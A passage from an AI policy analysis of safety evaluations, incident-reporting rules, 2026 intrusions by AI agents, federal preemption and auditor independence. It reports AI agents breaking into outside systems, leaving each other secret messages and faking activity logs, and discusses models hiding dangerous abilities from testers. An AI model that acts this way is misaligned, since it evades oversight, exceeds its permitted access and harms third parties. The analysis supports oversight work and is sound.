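This evidence suggests that tests can justify precautions even though they can't certify safety. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took this view of Zero Energy. The centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still urges organisations to fix software flaws within hours and to take offline any systems they can't protect. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

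The measures he recommends would make sense even if the test overestimated the danger, because they also stop human attackers. Banning the model would require better evidence, since a false alarm would deprive people of a useful product.

Weak tests can be worse than none, because people relax other precautions when a model passes. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and each would do $1 billion of damage. A safeguard on all the models would prevent three quarters of the damage, leaving $5 billion. Officials then introduce a test that catches 12 of the dangerous models, ban those, and let developers remove the safeguard from every model that passes. The eight dangerous models that the test missed do $8 billion of damage, $3 billion more than with the safeguard alone.

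If officials kept the safeguard on the models that passed, the damage would fall to $2 billion. The weak test is therefore useful if officials use it only to add precautions, but harmful if developers can drop precautions by passing it. Dropping this safeguard would be justified only if the test caught more than 15 of the 20.

Laws should therefore require much stronger evidence from a developer that wants to escape a duty than from an official who wants to impose a modest one. The EU already does something similar when it classifies models. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has extra duties unless it can show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The drawback is that safe models keep safeguards they don't need, some of which will block legitimate requests. This approach also doesn't stop a hospital from postponing repairs because it heard that the latest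 model had passed its safety evaluation.

Researchers could measure how much weight passing a safety evaluation deserves. They could give testers 40 models, half of them secretly trained to have a dangerous ability and hide it. A pass would deserve some trust if the testers found 19 of those 20 models, but little if they found only ten. Researchers could also count how many of the models that passed turned out to be dangerous within a year, as people found better tools and prompts. For behaviour, they could compare how often a model breaks rules in tests and in monitored everyday use.

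Answering the biology question would require a larger trial with current models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in the 2025 trial. If the larger trial found no benefit from models that score very highly on written tests, regulators would have good reason to stop treating those scores as a sign of danger from novices. If it found that the completion rate doubled, the written tests would be a better warning than the 2025 trial suggested.

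## Whether incident reports reach the authorities in time

Safety evaluations miss some dangers, so governments also need to know when something goes wrong. The developer often finds out first, and is sometimes the only one who can. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems, and some of those break-ins did not become public for at least three months.

### What a report is for

A report can help the authorities respond to an emergency, help other companies avoid the same failure, and give enforcers evidence. These uses require different information, at different speeds. In the hospital attack, the company that makes the records software needs to know within hours which flaw the attackers used, because other hospitals are still exposed. Other developers need to know why monitoring failed, which may take weeks to work out. An attorney general needs records of who knew what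 and when, but can wait months for them if the developer keeps its logs.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that when rapid reporting would interfere with the response, a company should send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. The EU's Code of Practice works roughly this way. A signatory sends an initial report within days, an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

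California requires only one report, which the developer may amend if it learns more. The report must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet this standard without saying how long its agents were outside its control before anyone noticed, or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena list both among the most important questions, and want agencies to have the power to decide what reports must contain and to investigate.

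*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, says legislators may lock in bad policy if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. Incident reports are supposed to give them better evidence, but the Carnegie report says California still has to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

### What counts as an incident

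New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. The FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories but drops the injury requirement from two. The EU's Code bases its definition on the harm or security breach that a model contributed to.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
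| Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only outside a test designed to elicit this, and if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the states | Only if it leads to a listed harm or breach |
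| Harm on the scale of a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A single death | Only if it results from theft of weights or loss of control | If it involves loss of control | Yes, if the model contributed to it |

Suppose a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights and spends two months removing its safeguards. California's law doesn't require the developer to report the theft during that time, because nobody has been hurt yet. Under the Code or the federal bill, officials would learn of the theft in time to warn likely targets.

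The Code is also the only one of these texts that clearly covers serious harm to one person's mental or physical health. A provider might therefore have to report a suicide to which its chatbot contributed. The American definitions mostly leave such a death to the courts.

The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents covered by the EU AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, and a cyberattack that causes none of these isn't on the list. A company that hasn't signed the Code therefore has some room to argue that it need not report a break-in that did little damage.

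None of these texts requires a developer to report every near miss. Under the Code, developers provide data on near misses only when these seem connected to a serious incident. The federal bill comes closest, because it covers a loss of control that harms nobody, but it doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that leaves its test environment probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers an agent that keeps running for ten seconds after being told to stop.

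### When the clock starts

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock | What officials must publish or pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | No regular publication |
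| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | The developer discovers the incident | Anonymised totals every year from 2027, to the legislature and governor |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it | Annual reports |
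| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred; for the 24-hour limit, it discovers the incident | Anonymised totals every year from 2028, to Congress and the President |

Every deadline in the table runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a report can meet a short deadline and still arrive long after the incident. In the Australian case, an AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. If the developer had discovered the access on 8 September, it would have met a 72-hour deadline.

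The federal bill's "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay its report than a test based on discovery does. Suppose engineers see strange network traffic on 1 June, find an agent's messages on an outside server on 4 June, and finish their investigation on 20 June. Under a 72-hour rule based on discovery, a company that counts from the end of its investigation would report by 23 June. Under the bill, it would probably have to report by 7 June, three days after the engineers found the messages.

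In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An early signal isn't necessarily enough for a reasonable belief, and hindsight makes it look clearer than it was. A regulator would need the company's internal messages to decide whether the signals were enough, but neither California's law nor the incident provisions of the federal bill give the office that receives the reports the power to demand those messages.

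### The intrusions of 2026

| Intrusion | When it happened | First known notice or disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face made it public on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | 8 to 10 days until OpenAI's statement |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | Tests from April onwards | Anthropic made it public on 30 July | About three months or more for any in April |
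| A German website (OpenAI agents) | May | Reuters reported it in September | More than three months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Notice to the government on 10 September | 84 days |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It first disclosed the break-in in a blog post on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, and the next day it published a statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). In an update on 29 July, OpenAI said it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to confirm what the models had done and whether they had affected anyone else.

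OpenAI's public statement came sooner than any of the deadlines above would have required, if they are counted from 20 July. But the victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI did. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, also describes this order of events. A less capable victim might not have noticed the attack.

California's law was in force, but it probably didn't require a report. Three of its four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena found in July that each of its elements was open to dispute. Nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test measured hacking ability but wasn't designed to elicit such deception. The hardest element to show was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the damage was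 limited and nobody was injured.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. An official who had read these findings might reasonably decide differently, but would still have to judge whether the attack involved a catastrophic risk.

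The EU's Code is more likely to cover the attack. OpenAI has signed it, and it calls for a report within five days of a serious cyberattack, which would have meant by 25 July. But the Commission and some lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules apply to models that escape during internal tests. Even if they did apply, the Commission couldn't have punished a late report in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

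#### Anthropic's three organisations and the German website

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. These cases involved no known injury that would bring them under California's law, SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that neither Anthropic's incidents nor a similar one at Meta triggered the law, and Mission Local reports that it also missed the case of the German website.

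The Code might have required a report to the AI Office if the breaches were serious and the models fell within the Act. Anthropic's five days to report would have begun when it learned that its models were involved, which may have been long after April.

Even the federal bill might miss some cases like Anthropic's. If a developer tells a model to attack a simulated network but accidentally connects the test to the internet, and the model attacks a real company, the model may have done roughly what it was told. The developer made a serious mistake, but it could argue that it never lost control of the model. A rule covering any unauthorised access by a developer's model to another organisation's systems would apply whether or not the developer had lost control.

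#### The Medicare portal

California's law didn't require a report on the Australian case either, unless someone was hurt. It is also doubtful that the Code covers a break-in to an Australian government system, because the EU's duties mainly concern risks in Europe.

Australia's data breach law places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information. That works when the organisation discovers the breach itself, but works badly when an AI developer's logs contain the only clear sign of it, because the organisation can't report something it doesn't know about. A developer should therefore have its own duty to tell the affected organisation, separate from its report to a regulator. California's law contains no such duty, although it requires a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

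### Attempts to widen the rules

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's defences "and compromise the third party's confidential information". This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the word "and" could exclude an agent that takes over a website without reading anything confidential, and the quoted wording doesn't require developers to report what their monitoring finds.

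State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He may be right, since that bill would have covered a model acting on its own even if it caused no injury. However, the bill also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument as it can under SB 53.

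In Congress, Representative Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting. Lau and colleagues also describe a new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence. The caucus could inform Congress, but it cannot itself compel developers to hand over records.

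### What the authorities say they received

Cal OES has a portal where developers and the public can report incidents, but the web page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports. The state doesn't have to produce its first annual totals until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES has received no reports, it could mean that no qualifying incident has occurred, that developers read the law narrowly, or that they are breaking it.

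Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could learn about dangerous models from these summaries before an incident, but a company that makes no assessment may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties of this kind reward companies for skipping assessments, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

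Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission acknowledged in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but she gave no number or dates, so we can't tell whether the companies met the Code's deadlines. The Commission also has few people to read the reports. The unit responsible for enforcement has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

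Voluntary disclosure has provided most of the public detail. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, study the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation had worked. They could therefore say a good deal about how the agents behaved, but much less about when OpenAI should have known.

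### Employees and the public as sources

Anyone can report a critical safety incident through California's portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider also has to explain why the incident qualifies, which is difficult without knowing whether a model deceived its developer. A hospital whose network has crashed may not know an AI agent was involved.

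Employees know more, but California's whistleblower rules protect only those who work on the risk of such incidents. A network engineer who notices strange traffic may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The law also defines an incident narrowly. If it doesn't require a company to report an escape, an employee who reveals the escape can't claim to be exposing a failure to report, and has to meet the harder test of showing a specific danger from a catastrophic risk.

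The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. Once an employee proves that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company must also send monthly updates on its investigation to anyone who uses its internal channel, and its directors must see the disclosures every quarter unless a disclosure accuses them. The FRONTIER Act would let employees report confidentially as members of the public, but it wouldn't protect their jobs.

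The EU's AI Office also has whistleblower and complaint channels, through which it can learn of incidents that a developer has not reported. These channels would be especially useful for detecting harms that build up from many small cases, which a single incident report is unlikely to reveal.

### Too many reports

Companies and officials have good reason to fear too many trivial reports. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Officials would learn nothing about an AI company's models from a report of a stolen laptop, for example. But a rule can exclude such reports by covering only incidents caused by a model's own conduct or involving the theft of a model.

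The likely number of reports also seems manageable. If five companies each reported 80 cases a year, close to the number of losses of control that OpenAI has admitted to California, officials would receive 400. An analyst who spent four hours on each would need 1,600 hours, slightly less than a full working year. Serious cases would take far longer, but officials could pick them out of the 400.

Aviation handles many more reports. NASA's confidential system, through which pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, receives around 100,000 a year. Aircraft operators must also notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. AI agents may eventually produce incidents faster than people can read about them, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to narrow the categories of reportable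 incidents once they understand a type of event well.

### Reports as evidence against the company

A developer that reports an escape may be handing the attorney general the start of a lawsuit. Suppose reporting would cost it *R* in legal expenses and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a probability *q* that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it pays *R* plus a fine *F*. Reporting is cheaper only if

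*R* < *q* × (*R* + *F*).

If *R* is $20 million and *q* is 30%, the fine has to exceed about $47 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would exceed $47 million after about seven weeks.

Legislators could instead lower the cost of honest reporting. Suppose protection for the report cut that cost to $5 million, while a company caught hiding an incident still faced the full $20 million plus California's $1 million fine. Hiding the incident would then cost 0.3 × $21 million = $6.3 million on average, so the company would report it even though the fine is small.

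Aviation and cybersecurity law both give some protection to those who report incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, limits the use of companies' reports in lawsuits and enforcement. If a company doesn't report, officials can subpoena the information and use it to support a prosecution or regulatory action.

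An AI law should probably bar the use of a company's incident report as a confession, but still allow lawsuits over the conduct it describes. An attorney general could still obtain the company's logs and sue over a reckless test, which would preserve much of the deterrent effect of liability. The company would still have some reason to fear reporting, because an official who has read the report knows which logs to ask for.

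### Leaked security details

Incident reports may describe unfixed software flaws, and a government database of how AI agents have escaped would be a valuable target for hackers. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its officials must strongly consider security and trade secrets before passing them to other agencies. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know.

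Too much secrecy also causes problems. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, because a finding that matters to national security could stay with a state agency that can do little about it. They also point out that public discussion of the Hugging Face attack allowed outside experts, including employees of rival companies, to help people understand it.

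The need to protect the details of a flaw can justify delaying publication, but it hardly justifies leaving a victim uninformed for 84 days. Security researchers commonly tell the software maker about a flaw privately and publish the details later, often after about 90 days. AI developers could similarly warn the victim and the software maker at once, send the regulator an account without working attack code, and publish the lessons once the flaw is fixed.

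### How to tell whether reporting works

Readers will learn little from annual totals alone. If reports fall from 60 to 30, developers may have become better at containing their agents or at avoiding the duty to report, or the agents may have become better at avoiding detection. Authorities should also publish an anonymised record of each incident, showing when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the authority received the report and when the victim was notified. The record should also state who first raised the alarm and whether the report led to a warning, a fix or an investigation. Because there are so few frontier developers, some readers will guess which company was involved, so authorities may need to delay publishing the details of a few cases.

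They could also estimate how many incidents they never hear about by comparing developers' reports with a separate list from victims, employees and journalists. If developers report 40 incidents, the other sources find 20, and eight appear on both lists, then developers reported 40% of the incidents that others found. If the two lists are independent, the true total is about

40 × 20 / 8 = 100.

The lists won't be fully independent, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. But if the share reported rose from 40% to 90% over three years, and victims typically received notice in two days instead of 84, that would be good evidence that the system was working. Repeat incidents would help show whether companies were learning from the reports. If the authorities circulated a warning about a badly isolated test environment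 in March and three other companies made the same mistake by September, either the right people didn't see the warning or they weren't persuaded by it.

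## How responsibilities are divided among public bodies and auditors

Overseeing a frontier developer involves at least six jobs: deciding what counts as safe enough, testing models, receiving incident reports, auditing the company, ordering changes, and punishing violations. Governments have divided these jobs among different bodies and left some unassigned. The division matters because an incident report does little good if the office that receives it can't make anyone act on it.

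| Job | EU | US federal government | California | New York (from January 2027) | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Commission, through the Code; providers set their own risk limits | No general owner; the NSA sets a threshold for voluntary cyber tests | Developers write their own frameworks | Developers write their own frameworks; a state office oversees them | No owner | Cyberspace Administration (CAC) and other ministries, mainly for content |
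| Testing | Providers and outside experts; the AI Office can also test | CAISI and security agencies, by agreement | No public owner | No public owner | UK AISI, by agreement | Companies, then provincial CAC offices |
| Receiving reports | AI Office | No owner | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | No owner | CAC, for cybersecurity incidents |
| Auditing | Staff inside the company, under the Code | Auditors the companies hire, under the White House Accord | No owner under SB 53 | No owner | No owner | No owner |
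| Ordering changes | Commission | No general owner; Commerce has used export controls | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | No owner | CAC |
| Punishing | Commission | FTC, for deception | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | No owner | CAC and the police |

"No owner" means that no public body has this task for frontier models specifically, though general laws may still apply. No government in the table legally requires an independent audit yet, but Illinois will from 2028.

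Gaps between public bodies' responsibilities can matter as much as responsibilities assigned to no one. If UK AISI found that a new model could shut down a hospital network, it could tell the developer and other officials, but no British body has a specific power to keep the model off the market. In California, the emergency office that learns of an incident would have to rely on the attorney general to act, and the attorney general would have to persuade a judge.

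The FRONTIER Act would assign most of the federal responsibilities. The new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, receive reports and license IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce could order changes, and the Attorney General could sue. But the Act does not ensure that reports of serious danger reach the Secretary. Only an IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and only very large developers would have to hire an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are about five such developers. If a smaller developer reported that it had lost control of a model, the Under Secretary would have to review the report but would have no duty to pass it on.

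The EU avoids most of these handovers by giving the Commission nearly every job. The drawback is that one institution publishes the guidance, investigates the company and sets the fine, and a company that thinks it was treated unfairly must go to the Court of Justice. Separating the jobs can also make companies more open. A developer may show UK AISI an embarrassing result partly because the institute can't fine it.

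### Brussels and the national authorities

National authorities still supervise many of the products that companies build on general-purpose models. Suppose a firm uses another company's model to build software that decides which emergency patients a Portuguese hospital sees first, and the software keeps sending heart attack patients to the back of the queue. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, from December 2027, the Portuguese authority would investigate. If it can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

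The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, moves more of this work to the EU level. As Christoph described the proposal in May, the AI Office would have sole authority over AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and over those that form part of a very large online platform. That makes sense for ChatGPT, since separating the product from OpenAI's model would be artificial. It also gives more work to an office that was already short of staff.

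### Executive Order 14365 and the FTC's theory

In the United States, people disagree about whether states should regulate frontier developers at all. Congress could settle this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House then tried to restrain the states without legislation.

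President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 and ordered the attorney general to create a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

An executive order can't displace state law by itself. Under the Constitution, state law is overridden only by the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress, and rules that agencies make with power from Congress. An executive order is mostly an instruction to federal officials. The president can use one to direct the Justice Department to sue California, but not to make California stop enforcing SB 53. To win, the department has to show that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal law, for example by compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment. The broadband condition is open to a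 similar challenge, because Congress controls federal spending and a state could argue that Congress never attached an AI condition to the money.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the proposal describes state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

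EPIC is right that the statement wouldn't displace state law by itself, since a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, but a court could still agree with the FTC's reading. Courts find implied preemption when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. If a state required a chatbot to give answers that its developer knew were misleading, the developer could argue that obeying would break the federal ban on deception. This argument hardly applies to SB 53, because a company can publish a safety framework and follow it without deceiving anyone.

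Federal pressure may still have had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado had already postponed the Act once, though, so the challenges may not have been decisive. In Utah, a frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the state senate and plans to reintroduce it.

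Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that displacing state AI laws will take a bipartisan deal, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The 99 to 1 vote suggests that this is right.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act offered one such deal, combining federal duties on frontier developers with a three-year preemption clause, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the deal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy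 group, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The July bill is narrower. Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Its savings clauses leave in place generally applicable laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and rules on what states themselves buy and use.

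On 19 November Representative Trahan proposed changing section 9(b) to "floor preemption", which would make federal law a minimum. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her office released a summary but not the full text, so the last column of this table is partly a guess.

| State rule | July bill | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a safety framework | Displaced, if "new" covers existing laws | Stands where it is stricter than federal law |
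| Illinois's annual audits | Displaced, if "new" covers existing laws | Stands where they are stricter |
| A lawsuit over false safety claims, under general consumer law | Stands | Presumably stands |
| Utah's proposed child protection plans for chatbots | Probably stands | Presumably stands |
| A rule that hospitals must test AI tools before using them | Stands | Presumably stands |
| An outside audit as a condition of selling to the state | Probably stands | Presumably stands |

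The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean rules that states pass after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would survive. But according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at existing laws, including SB 53, which suggests that "new" means additional to the federal duties. If Congress didn't clarify the word, a court would have to decide what it means.

It is also unclear whether the federal bill would override California's whistleblower protections. They aren't obviously rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting, but a company could argue that protecting an employee who reports an incident is part of regulating incident reports. If the company won, the employee would lose her state protection, and the federal bill would not replace it.

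The savings clauses may be hard to apply to a company that both develops a model and runs a product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A state rule about ChatGPT could count as regulating the use of AI, which the bill allows, or as regulating a developer, which the bill may not allow.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens to section 9 if a court strikes down the federal duties. Judges usually remove only the invalid part of a statute. If they held that the transparency duties violated the First Amendment, the ban on state transparency rules could remain with no federal duties to replace those rules. Adding one sentence that makes the preemption conditional on the duties would fix this.

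States would keep a limited role in enforcement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, a state attorney general who opts in can sue for the federal penalties. Once the U.S. Attorney General has sued, no state can start a case against the same company for the same violations, and any earlier state case over them is paused. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle for very little. If the federal case ended with a binding decision on the merits, an earlier state case would stay paused.

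### One rulebook or fifty

Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. He says that differing state rules raise costs, especially for small businesses, and may lead some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

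The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have the frontier laws that section 9(b) targets, and two of those laws are largely copies of the third. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can meet New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one, for example by applying the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Schruers would have a stronger case if twenty states passed laws with different definitions of an incident.

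Fiefia prefers to divide responsibility by subject, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handling fraud, deepfakes and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is sensible in principle, because an attack on hospitals in Ohio could start with a model that a company trained in California. But it assumes that Congress will act, and Fiefia doubts that it will pass a comprehensive law within a year. He also calls three years "a lifetime in AI" and objects to freezing state rules for that long.

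A federal minimum would let states respond to new dangers, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only if somebody is hurt, while federal law allows 72 hours and also covers escapes that hurt nobody. Neither law is stricter overall, so the simplest solution is to compare them rule by rule. A company would then report injuries within 24 hours and other incidents within 72. That would protect people well but give industry less of the uniformity it wants. Alan Butler of EPIC suggests that Congress avoid the problem by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own.

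### When the company chooses its checker

Private bodies do much of the checking in these systems, partly because governments can't easily match the salaries of people who know how to test frontier models. California's governor signed SB 813, which covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which covers AI auditors.

SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to recognise private bodies that would certify AI models. In that early version, developers of certified models would have had a defence if sued over an injury. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose a lenient certifier, which could have saved them millions in court. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, let people report auditors' misconduct, and limited auditors'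 ties to the companies they check.

The FRONTIER Act goes into more detail on licensing. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose where its money comes from, and describe the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences, and an IVO could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

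The licensing process could also be slow. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the Under Secretary then licensed the first IVO at the end of December, the existing very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. The first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

The bill makes the developer retain the IVO, so the developer would choose it and presumably pay it. This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an IVO expects to earn $100 million from a client over ten years, and thinks a damning report would give the client a 40% chance of leaving. Honesty then costs the IVO $40 million on average. If it approves a bad plan instead, it risks its licence, which is worth perhaps $300 million across all its clients. Honesty pays only if the chance of losing the licence is above

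40 / 300 ≈ 13%.

There are only about five very large developers, so each client would matter a great deal to an auditor. The chance of an auditor losing its licence over a bad assessment also depends on an Under Secretary having enough staff to notice it.

Accountants have long had this problem. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work in one year. An auditor in that position could lose more than half its income from a client by objecting to the accounts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms. The act also gave independent directors,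 instead of managers, the power to hire the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

The FRONTIER Act applies some of these lessons. It bans financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on whether IVOs are still independent. The bill doesn't itself require developers to change auditors periodically or clearly prohibit auditors from selling them other services, though a large consulting contract might count as a financial interest.

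The more thorough solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. Good evidence for this comes from an experiment with auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories hired one group of auditors themselves, as usual. Economists assigned the other group to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The second group was much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

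The Gujarat auditors' work was easier to check than AI auditors' work, because another person could repeat the same measurement and see whether they had lied. Schruers argues that legislators first need to say what an AI audit measures and against which standard. Even a fully independent IVO could be wrong, and nobody could detect the error without a way to recheck its judgment. It would therefore make sense to assign IVOs and pay them from a common fund, and to have a public tester repeat a sample of their tests.

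### Staff and money

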